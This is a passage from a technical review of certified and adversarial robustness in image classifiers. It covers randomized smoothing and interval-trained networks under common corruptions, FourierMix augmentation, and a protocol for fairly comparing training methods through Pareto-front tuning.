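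*PRBench* averages PR only over images that a network classifies correctly when clean, on the grounds that keeping a wrong label is not a meaningful kind of robustness. This is a reasonable measure of stability, but it excludes images that adversarially trained networks misclassify even without noise. Multiplying PR by clean accuracy gives the average share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both when clean and under noise. The last two columns of the table give this product for the ResNet-18 networks. AT-PR is a form of adversarial training designed for probabilistic robustness.

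| Training | Clean | PR, 0.03 | PR, 0.12 | Product, 0.03 | Product, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 99.41% | 85.32% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

Under weak noise, the ordinary network correctly classifies about nine percentage points more of the test set than the PGD-trained one. Under strong uniform noise, PGD training only matches training on Gaussian noise. PGD training does better under Gaussian noise at the 0.12 setting, with a product of 76.7% against 65.8% for the network trained on Gaussian noise. The benchmark's claim that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with adversarial training therefore holds only if clean accuracy is ignored, and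 Zhang and colleagues do list lower clean accuracy among the drawbacks.

AT-PR has the best product of 0.12, but it took 160 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for training on uniform noise.

The definition allows any distribution of perturbations, including fog of random density, but *PRBench* uses uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. Much of the strength of this noise is at high frequencies, where adversarial training helped most on CIFAR-10-C. A high score on *PRBench* is therefore little evidence of robustness to fog or low contrast.

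## Certified networks on corrupted images

A certificate for a clean image does not cover the same image with snow added. Kireev and colleagues found that the average Euclidean distance between CIFAR-10 images and their snowy versions ranged from 2.92 at the lowest severity to 12.17 at the highest. A smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above 0.95, which is below even the lowest of these averages.

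Certified training might still make a network more accurate on corrupted images, or make it possible to certify the network's predictions in a neighbourhood around the corrupted image itself. These effects are separate, since a network could label most foggy images correctly even if almost none of those predictions could be certified.

### Interval-trained networks on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C

Mao and colleagues tested their CTBENCH networks on corruptions that were not used in training. They scored each network by its retained share, which is its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean images. This equals one minus the relative loss described earlier.

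By this measure, certified training beat ordinary training on most of the 15 MNIST-C corruptions. The clear exception was brightness, where adversarial training also failed. Unlike adversarial training, certified training helped on digits reduced to their edges, but it did worse than adversarial training on the inverted stripe. The choice between a training radius of 0.1 and 0.3 made little difference for most corruptions.

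The ranking by certified accuracy did not match the ranking by retained share. However, the six certified networks are within 0.31 points of each other in certified accuracy at each MNIST radius, so their order depends partly on chance, and the mismatch is limited evidence against certified accuracy as a predictor.

On CIFAR-10-C, the certified networks also retained a larger share of their accuracy overall than the ordinary one did. Both certified and adversarial training helped with blur, noise and pixelation, but did worse than ordinary training on brightness and contrast. Mao and colleagues suggest that these methods help only near the original image and that global changes fall outside that region. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because strong noise is just as far outside the region.

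### What the retained share hides

A network whose accuracy drops from 50% on clean images to 45% on corrupted images has a retained share of 0.90. One that drops from 90% to 72% has a retained share of 0.80, although its accuracy on corrupted images is 27 percentage points higher.

On MNIST, the certified networks' clean accuracies (98.48% to 99.18%) are close to the ordinary network's (99.50%), so a network that keeps a clearly larger share of its clean accuracy on corrupted images also has higher accuracy on those images.

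On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network in CTBENCH has 91.27% clean accuracy, and the networks certified for 8/255 have 48% to 54%. Even if the best certified network lost no accuracy to corruption, the ordinary network would do worse only if it retained less than 0.59 of its clean accuracy. The ordinary network of Yin and colleagues retained 0.80 on CIFAR-10-C. At that rate, the CTBENCH network would label about 73% of corrupted images correctly, probably far more than any network certified for 8/255 would.

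The comparison is closer at 2/255. MTL-IBP has 78.82% clean accuracy and would need to keep about 93% of that under corruption to reach 73%. Plain IBP has 67.49% and would fall short even if it lost none. Certified training on CIFAR-10 therefore probably makes accuracy more stable under corruption but not higher, at least at the larger radius.

Some Lipschitz networks have much better clean accuracy, but they have rarely been tested on corrupted images. Their evaluations typically cover certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, as in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the CPL network. *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) tested networks trained with a Lipschitz penalty under Gaussian noise, on CIFAR-10 and another small image set. Good results on noise would not show how well such networks handle fog, since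 adversarial training often improves accuracy on noisy images but lowers it on foggy ones.

The Lipschitz bound also certifies too small a radius to cover typical snow corruption. With L = 1, even a margin of 2.0, larger than any that Lai and colleagues plotted, certifies a radius of 1.41, which is less than half the average size of the mildest snow corruption.

### Certificates shrink most in fog and low contrast

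Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022), in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, measured how large a smoothed classifier's certificates are when the input is corrupted. They certified 500 images for each CIFAR-10-C corruption at each severity, with σ = 0.25, and computed the average certified radius, in which a wrong prediction counts as a radius of zero.

The study sorted the corruptions into three groups by frequency. Noise, pixelation and JPEG compression were in the high-frequency group, the blurs and elastic distortion in the middle one, and brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast in the low-frequency one. Certificates shrank most in the low-frequency group, by up to 54% at the highest severity.

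The supplement to *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* gives the radius for each corruption, averaged over the five severities:

| Training method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Fog | Contrast | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.461 | 0.448 | 0.439 | 0.187 | 0.137 | 0.363 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.519 | 0.483 | 0.451 | 0.222 | 0.175 | 0.411 |
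| MACER | 0.539 | 0.509 | 0.477 | 0.232 | 0.185 | 0.426 |

With noise augmentation, the average radius falls by 59% in fog and 70% under low contrast, but by only 5% under brightness changes. Without fog and contrast, the low-frequency group would average 0.393, higher than the middle group's 0.353. The weakness therefore comes more from these two corruptions than from low frequencies in general.

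On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius fell from 0.600 on clean images to 0.256 on corrupted ones. On images corrupted with fog, it was only 0.013.

To check whether the pattern depended on one benchmark, Sun, Mehra and colleagues repeated Yin and colleagues' test with single waves, but measured the certified radius instead of errors. For all three training methods, the average radius was below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies and much larger at high frequencies. This supports a frequency bias, but it doesn't explain why brightness changes, which are close to a uniform shift, did so little damage.

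A simpler mechanism may account for fog and contrast, which both reduce the differences between pixels. If a corruption halves every pixel's distance from the image's average value, smoothing with σ = 0.25 makes the content as hard to recognise as smoothing with σ = 0.5 would at full contrast. The corruption also halves the distance between two images with the same average brightness. If they belong to different classes, this halves the largest radius that any classifier could certify for both. A uniform brightness shift changes neither the contrast nor these distances.

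Sun, Mehra and colleagues argue that the low-frequency corruptions are not simply too difficult, because networks designed for corruptions stay accurate on them. But those networks classify images without added noise, and they can be accurate without having a large certified radius. Part of the certified networks' loss on these corruptions may therefore be unavoidable.

Another experiment suggests that added noise itself reduces accuracy in bad weather. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) placed a generative model in front of an ordinary network to clean its inputs. These are the accuracies on three groups of CIFAR-10-C corruptions:

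| Input treatment | Noise | Blur | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.37% | 72.74% | 86.23% |
| Add noise with σ = 0.25, then clean | 84.68% | 75.52% | 77.98% |
| Clean without adding noise | 84.58% | 73.12% | 86.39% |

Adding noise lowered accuracy on weather corruptions by about eight points, and there was no such drop without it. The purified network is not a certified classifier, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about smoothing.

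The average radius can fall because more labels are wrong or because the certificates are smaller, since it equals accuracy multiplied by the average radius of the correct predictions. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* separated these two effects on clean CIFAR-10 images. As σ rose from 0.12 to 3.00, the average radius of correctly classified images grew from 0.34 to 1.80, but the average over all images ended at 0.32, so only about 18% of predictions were correct and certified at σ = 3.00. Sun, Mehra and colleagues do not separate the two effects for fog, so their averages do not show how often the smoothed classifier was wrong.

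Interval-trained networks have a similar weakness. The supplement compares certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 for two ResNet-18 networks. The one trained with an improved version of CROWN-IBP fell from 39.1% on clean images to 24.9% on the low-frequency group, and the smoothed one fell from 65.0% to 42.8%. Both kept about 65% of their certified accuracy, although they are certified in different ways.

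### FourierMix

Because Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies and photographs are not, training on noise disturbs fine detail much more, relative to its strength, than it disturbs broad patterns. Sun, Mehra and colleagues designed an augmentation called FourierMix to spread the disturbance evenly:

- It splits the image into waves, multiplies the amplitude of each by a random factor near 1 and slightly shifts its phase, which determines where the wave's peaks lie. With factors between 0.7 and 1.3, an amplitude of 100 changes by up to 30 and an amplitude of 1 by up to 0.3.
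- It turns the waves back into an image and blends this with a geometrically transformed copy of the original.
- It repeats the process several times and mixes the results with the original image.

They combined FourierMix with a two-level consistency loss. One level penalises differing predictions across noisy copies of the same augmented image, and the other does so across augmented versions of the same original. The table shows the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C. "Simple consistency" is an earlier, single-level loss.

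| Training method | Clean | All corruptions | Low-frequency group | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.187 |
| Noise augmentation, simple consistency | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.346 | 0.235 |
| AugMix, two-level consistency | 0.520 | 0.437 | 0.369 | 0.252 |
| FourierMix alone | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.326 | 0.220 |
| FourierMix, two-level consistency | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.275 |

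The full method raises the average radius over all corruptions by 27% compared with noise augmentation. Simple consistency achieves more than three quarters of that gain without FourierMix. FourierMix matters more for the low-frequency group, where simple consistency achieves only about half of the gain. Even with the full method, fog cuts the average radius by 49%, and the best average radius in fog on ImageNet was 0.041.

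Results on one set of corruptions did not always carry over to another. Adding AutoAugment to noise augmentation raised the average radius on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.372, but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second set of ten corruptions. Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between AutoAugment's operations and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

They therefore built CIFAR-10-F, a benchmark of 192 test sets that together cover the whole frequency range. Each set combines one of three strengths, four frequency spreads and 16 central frequencies. On average, FourierMix did 11.8% better on this benchmark than AugMix with the same consistency loss. The benchmark may favour FourierMix because the same group designed both around frequency, though the two use different formulas.

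Adapting the network at test time by recomputing its batch-normalisation averages on the corrupted images slightly reduced the average radius, from 0.363 to 0.356.

### Provably stable on the wrong label

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and corruption makes wrong predictions more common. Certified accuracy excludes predictions that are stable but wrong, which requires knowing the correct labels. Those labels are unavailable in actual use, so certificates can help flag errors only if wrong predictions are harder to certify than correct ones.

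Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, tested small networks on photographs of ten classes of German traffic sign. Certificates worked well as a filter on clean images. In a rounded example, requiring a small certified radius reduced the share of images accepted and classified correctly from 90% to 80%, and the share accepted and misclassified from 8% to 2%. Accuracy among accepted images rose from about 92% to about 98%.

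They then altered the signs and measured how well the certified ℓ∞ radius separates correct from wrong predictions. The separation score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a larger radius than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. (Statisticians call it the area under the ROC curve.)

| Change | PGD-trained: accuracy | Separation | Ordinary: accuracy | Separation | Fully connected: accuracy | Separation |
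|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 87.7% | 92.7% | 85.7% | 84.8% | 81.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 85.7% | 82.4% | 91.7% | 79.7% | 77.9% | 66.9% |
| Rotation up to 30° | 71.9% | 77.2% | 63.8% | 69.0% | 59.0% | 70.4% |
| Scaling by 0.1 to 1 | 38.6% | 54.4% | 38.6% | 50.9% | 27.4% | 53.1% |

The first two networks are convolutional, and the third is an ordinarily trained network with four fully connected layers. Filtering was most needed under strong scaling, where most predictions were wrong, but the filter failed there because the certified radius hardly distinguished wrong predictions from correct ones.

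Franco and colleagues conclude that separation declines along with accuracy. The trend is clear from the first row to the last, but it has exceptions. Blur lowered the ordinary convolutional network's accuracy by only one point but its separation by six, and the fully connected network separated rotated signs better than blurred ones even though it classified them much less accurately.

They also prove that certificates become easy to obtain very far from the training data. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so an input x multiplied by a growing number α eventually enters one piece and stays there. Inside that piece the slope is constant while the margin generally keeps growing with α, so the certified radius grows too. For example, if the two scores are 2x and x, the margin is x. At x = 1, no change smaller than 1 can alter the label, and at x = 1,000, no change smaller than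 1,000 can.

Real pixel values are bounded, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's setting is unlikely in practice, so they also tested whether certificates distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. One network was trained on traffic signs and on unrelated pictures meant to lower its confidence on unfamiliar input. A random traffic sign had a larger certified radius than a random CIFAR-10 picture only 18.9% of the time, whereas the network's confidence was higher for the sign 97.9% of the time.

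The reversal does not always occur. The score was between 55% and 72% for traffic-sign networks without the unrelated pictures, and between 78% and 94% for networks trained on MNIST digits. But even in these cases, standard detectors of unfamiliar images usually did better. Franco and colleagues recommend using certificates together with such detectors.

### Guarantees for the corruption itself

A certificate can cover a large change if the perturbation set describes that change directly, such as every brightness shift up to some limit. Randomized smoothing can provide this by varying the brightness instead of adding independent noise to each pixel. The classifier votes over copies of the image x with brightness shift b,

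x + b · **1**, with b drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,

where **1** is an image of ones. If an attacker shifts the brightness first, the two shifts simply add up, so the attack moves the centre of the distribution, just as it does in ordinary smoothing. The same radius formula then applies to b.

With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guarantee covers every brightness shift up to 0.128. On a CIFAR-10 image, a shift of 0.128 has a Euclidean length of 7.1, more than seven times the largest radius that ordinary smoothing can certify at σ = 0.25. The certified distance is this large because the certificate covers only a single direction, so even a small change to one pixel falls outside it. The simple argument also doesn't account for clipping, which occurs when a shift pushes pixels past black or white.

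Rotation is harder because rotating a digital image requires estimating new pixel values from old ones. Two rotations in a row do not give exactly the same image as one rotation by the total angle. Franco and colleagues used DeepG to enclose all rotated versions of an image in a set defined by linear inequalities, then used a verifier to check the network on that set. They did the same for shearing and scaling, and found rotation the easiest of the three to certify. Computing the sets took so long that they could test only a few ranges. The certificates prove only that a prediction is stable, and some certified predictions were wrong.

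*GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to changes such as zoom blur and tests the resulting classifiers on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy improved on most of the corruptions tested, but these were all deterministic, meaning they always alter a given image in the same way. Accuracy was lower under adaptive attacks, as expected when an attacker chooses the change instead of it being random.

Because fog and frost have no short formula with one or two parameters, *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generator on pairs of clean and corrupted images. The perturbation set contains every image the generator can produce from a code of limited length, and smoothing adds noise to the code. For CIFAR-10 corruptions, codes of length up to 10.2 cover 75% of the learned changes. Smoothing with σ = 3.19 can in theory certify that far, but it certified no test images at that length.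 The noisy codes had a length of about 23, well beyond those of most real corruptions, so smoothing took the classifier's votes on unusually extreme images.

A guarantee for a learned perturbation set covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover real frost that the generator cannot reproduce. Sets defined by exact formulas have the same limit, so a guarantee for rotation does not cover a rotated sign in fog unless the set includes both changes together.

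## How to run a fair comparison

Differences in tuning, code and evaluation can affect results more than the choice of training method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one research group found IBP and PGD training almost tied under attack, while another, using the same CNN-7 network, found PGD training more than ten points ahead. Studies that reran older methods under equal conditions show how such conflicting results arise and how to avoid them.

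### Weak baselines and faulty code

Certified training takes a lot of compute, so papers often copy the results of older methods from the original publications instead of rerunning them. Mao and colleagues point out that the copied results were produced with different training schedules, verifiers and time limits, and with poorly tuned settings.

On MNIST at radius 0.3, the published certified accuracies were 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for the best recent method, so IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified (6.90% against 6.38%). After Mao and colleagues tuned both methods and used the same training schedule and verifier for each, the accuracies were 93.80% and 93.95%, and IBP left 2.48% more images uncertified. Averaged over three training runs, the accuracies differ by only 0.08 percentage points, which is less than the standard deviation of either method.

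Better baselines don't always remove the advantage. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the same calculation gives 28% with the published results and 24% with the new ones.

Some of the published code also computed the averages for batch normalisation incorrectly. When a batch is too large for memory, programs process it in parts and add up the gradients. Some normalised each part with its own averages, which are noisier than the whole batch's. Others used long-run averages when running PGD but the current batch's averages when computing the clean loss, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues used the full batch's averages throughout. This let them train on a mixture of clean and robust losses, which improved both clean and certified accuracy at small radii.

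Tuning seems to have mattered more than the corrected code for IBP on MNIST at 0.3. With the published settings, the corrected code gave 93.18%, 0.08 points above the published figure, and tuning added another 0.62 points. But the published figure was the best of three runs, so the corrected code may have contributed more than 0.08 points. Mao and colleagues also caution that the two effects can't be fully separated, because the corrected code allows settings that the old code did not.

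In another of their tests, the choice of code reversed the ranking of the methods. They trained a five-layer network with their own code and with the code published for MTL-IBP, using settings tuned for CNN-7. With their code, certified accuracy was 92.88% for IBP, 92.62% for SABR and 92.49% for MTL-IBP. With the MTL-IBP code, it was 81.81% for IBP, 90.87% for SABR and 91.45% for MTL-IBP.

A minor setting can matter as much as the choice of method. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, raising the weight of the ℓ1 penalty from 0.000001 to 0.000005 lowered IBP's certified accuracy by 1.88 points, from 55.99% to 54.11%. IBP and CROWN-IBP differ by 1.12 points in the same benchmark.

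### From single settings to Pareto fronts

Most certified training methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the weight α in MTL-IBP. A paper that reports one network per method therefore shows only one point on each method's trade-off curve, and the choice of points can determine which method looks better.

Suppose a method can produce three networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
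|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 64% |
| C | 74% | 62% |

Network B dominates C because it is better on both measures, but neither A nor B dominates the other. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front, along which one accuracy can rise only if the other falls. A researcher who tunes for certified accuracy alone would publish B, while one who tunes for the sum of the two accuracies would publish A.

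Kaulen and colleagues found both of these tuning goals in the literature, and most papers did not state a goal at all. They argue that researchers should compare whole fronts, and they developed an automated search to find them:

1. The search trains a network with 10 random settings. It then fits a statistical model that predicts clean and certified accuracy from the settings.
2. It repeatedly picks the setting that the model expects to extend the front most, trains a network with it and updates the model. Each search covers 100 settings.
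3. Three searches with different random seeds give 300 networks per method and benchmark, and the three fronts are merged into one.
4. Fast incomplete verifiers estimate certified accuracy during the search. A complete verifier then checks the networks on the front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If the front has more than five networks, it checks one from each group of near-duplicates.

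The search varies both the method's own settings and general ones such as the learning rate and training radius. It also sets minimum accuracies, such as 60% clean and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, to avoid wasting time on extreme trade-offs.

The table shows one network from each method's front, which Kaulen and colleagues chose for comparison with CTBENCH. All use CNN-7.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
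|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% | 32.12% | 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% | 30.82% | 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 56.06% | 34.26% | 42.10% | 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

CTBENCH still left some methods badly undertuned. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP later gained 8.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.8 points of certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the older methods' improvement to gradually shifting from the clean loss to the certified loss during training, a step that later papers had dropped. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR gained 11.5 points of clean accuracy and 6.5 points of certified accuracy. Another network on SABR's front reached 28.86% certified accuracy, which narrowed SABR's gap to MTL-IBP from 6.8 points to 1.8.

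These gains come from tuning, not new code. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks in their own software using published settings, their results were close to the published ones.

At 8/255, all four methods contributed networks to the joint front, which combines every method's results. Kaulen and colleagues report that IBP and CROWN-IBP lead where clean accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP lead where certified accuracy is high. In the table's examples, however, IBP has the highest certified accuracy and SABR the highest clean accuracy. The exact order probably means little, because the certified accuracies are within 1.1 points of each other and Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences of up to 0.5. The older methods are therefore still competitive at this radius, as they are on MNIST at 0.3, where IBP reached 94.00% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 93.73%.

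Newer methods have a clear advantage at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP had points on the joint front. SABR was generally better at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. In CTBENCH's single-point comparison, MTL-IBP was ahead on both measures on both datasets.

### Weak points of the search

The search uses fast verifiers to identify promising networks, and these work better for some training methods than for others. The rank correlation between fast and complete verification, computed over the networks on each front, averaged 0.76. It was 1.00 for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, so the search may have missed good MTL-IBP settings. These figures are rough because each correlation covers at most 13 networks, all already selected for doing well.

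The search also trains only one network per setting, so a setting can reach the front by luck. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three seeds, some that had been on the front were worse than others on both measures.

A short verification time limit is suitable for choosing settings, but a longer one is better for final results because it raises the certified accuracies. Kaulen and colleagues report that reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image preserved the CIFAR-10 fronts, though in their more detailed analysis they say only that it recovered most of the networks on them. At 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Tiny ImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds per image.

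Reducing the number of trials does more harm. Fifty trials per seed usually gave a good approximation of the front, but some important improvements appeared only after 75.

### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in certified training commonly choose settings by their accuracy on the test images and then report that same accuracy. This favours settings that happen to suit those images. Suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 60%, and chance shifts each measured accuracy by about half a point. The highest measured accuracy will then be about 60.8%. The expected inflation grows with the number of settings tried, so a method that gets more trials gains a larger unfair advantage.

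To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches using a random fifth of the training images to choose settings. The resulting fronts were worse than the original ones everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Setting aside training images may explain some of this difference, because it can lower accuracy unless the final network trains on all of them.

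Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well certified training generalises. Their own main results have the same problem, because they tuned on the test set to stay comparable with earlier papers. The accuracies in the table above are therefore probably too high, but the comparison between methods is fairer because every method got the same number of trials.

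### A proposal: tune separately for each kind of robustness

Kaulen and colleagues study only the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. We propose extending their approach to attacks and corruptions, which no study described here has done in full. Each method would have three Pareto fronts, plotting clean accuracy against certified accuracy, accuracy under attack, and accuracy under corruption.

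Separate tuning is necessary because a network tuned for certificates may be less accurate under attack than its training method allows. De Palma and colleagues got the best attack accuracy with a much smaller interval-loss weight than earlier work had used for certificates. Their first search for ForwAbs missed the best setting because the search range was too narrow.

The three fronts would show how well each method can do at each task, but not whether certified accuracy predicts attack accuracy. Testing that requires measuring both on the same networks. A search like that of Kaulen and colleagues produces 300 networks per method, and researchers could attack all of them and also test them on corrupted images. The networks would then need to be trained only once for all the tests. The original search took 237 hours for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

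Short attacks could guide the search as fast verifiers do, but the search would then favour networks that mask their gradients. The leading networks should therefore be tested with a stronger attack during the search, not only at the end. Tuning for corruption accuracy needs corruptions that are not in the final test.

### A protocol

1. Fix the norm, radius, architecture, training data and compute in advance. Otherwise, a method may look better only because it had a larger network or more images. The training data include the augmentation, which can change the ranking. In the experiments of Sournac and colleagues, IKL-AT had 0.7 points higher corruption accuracy than TRADES-EMFF with basic augmentation, but 3.8 points lower with Cutout. Equal numbers of passes through the data do not mean equal compute. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train with IBP, 18 with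 PGD and 36 with EDAC on the same type of GPU. A faster method should be free to use the time it saves on longer training or more attack steps.

2. Tune every method on held-out images, with the same number of trials, and then retrain on the full training set. This prevents inflated test results and weak baselines. If the best value lies at the edge of the search range, the range should be extended. Tuning should also be repeated at each radius. De Palma and colleagues tuned some methods only at 24/255, and the same settings cost a lot of attack accuracy at 12/255. All methods need the same rule for choosing the final network, too. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, N-FGSM had the lowest attack accuracy of three methods after the last pass through the data, at 2.20%. When De Palma and colleagues instead chose each method's best pass using PGD, N-FGSM had the highest, at 4.34%, although the differences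 were within the uncertainty.

3. Run the same attacks and the same verifier on every network. Mao and colleagues used different attacks on adversarially trained and certified networks. A fairer test would run all of these attacks on all networks and count an image as broken if any attack succeeds. Adaptive attacks are also needed for defences that mask gradients. The verifier needs the same time limit and the same hardware, since a faster computer gets more done in 100 seconds. It should also test far more than ten images per network. With a limit of 100 seconds, 500 random images take at most 14 hours. If none can be certified, certified accuracy is very probably below 0.6%. Papers should list undecided images separately from those with a known adversarial example.

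4. Test the classifier exactly as it will be used. For randomized smoothing, this means attacking the majority vote with the number of noisy copies used in practice, and counting abstentions as errors. For networks with batch normalisation, the attack, the verifier and the final classifier must all use the same stored averages. This step prevents a certificate for one classifier from being credited to another.

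5. Report clean accuracy, attack accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy on each corruption, over several training runs. An average over corruptions can hide a gain on noise and a loss on fog, and the share of clean accuracy retained can make an inaccurate network look good. Repeated runs show which differences could be due to chance. With AugMix, Sournac and colleagues measured 47.71% accuracy under AutoAttack for TRADES, with a standard deviation of 7.76 points over three runs. With Cutout, the standard deviation was only 0.37. A single run with AugMix could have put TRADES near the top of the ranking or far below every other method.

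6. Compare methods at the same clean accuracy. This separates greater robustness from a different choice of trade-off. In De Palma and colleagues' narrow win for IBP over PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, clean accuracy was 31.65% for IBP and 58.44% for PGD-10. A fair comparison would also include PGD-trained networks with settings that give up some of this clean accuracy for robustness, for example by training at a larger radius. If two fronts have no clean accuracies in common, the comparison should say so and not extrapolate.

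7. Compute rank correlations between the measures, first within each family of methods and then across families. A high correlation within a family means that certified accuracy can help choose among similar networks. Only a high correlation across families would justify using it to choose between, say, certified and adversarial training. Pooling everything can mislead in either direction, because differences between families may create a correlation or hide one. The number of networks matters as well. With twenty networks, a rank correlation of about 0.45 is significant at the 5% level, about half of what six networks require. Twenty settings of one method are not twenty independent methods, however, so they support a conclusion about that method only.

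A fair comparison should combine the last two steps. If networks with higher clean accuracy tend to do better on every measure, certified accuracy may correlate with accuracy under attack only because both rise with clean accuracy. Correlations among networks with similar clean accuracy would show whether certified accuracy adds any information.

### What small networks cannot show

Using the same architecture for every method can favour one of them, because interval bounds loosen with depth while adversarial training benefits from larger networks. A comparison on CNN-7 shows which method works better on that architecture, but not which gives the most robust classifier for a given amount of compute.

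The best architecture differs even among certified methods. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with five-layer and nine-layer networks and with wider and narrower versions of CNN-7. The wide CNN-7 did very well overall, but more than half of the points on SABR's front came from the standard version, and the fronts of MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP each included a five-layer network. These results are preliminary, and the limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured the smaller networks.

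A second comparison should therefore allow a different architecture for each method within the same compute budget. It should count test-time compute separately, because a smoothed classifier runs its network many times per image.

Complete verifiers often run out of time on large networks, so a correlation across small and large networks would partly measure how easy each network is to verify. Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing avoid this problem, but mostly for ℓ2 perturbations.

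Results on small images may not carry over to large photographs. For example, adversarial training produced a much smaller gain on ImageNet-100-C than on CIFAR-10-C. Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other datasets or for non-ℓ∞ perturbations.
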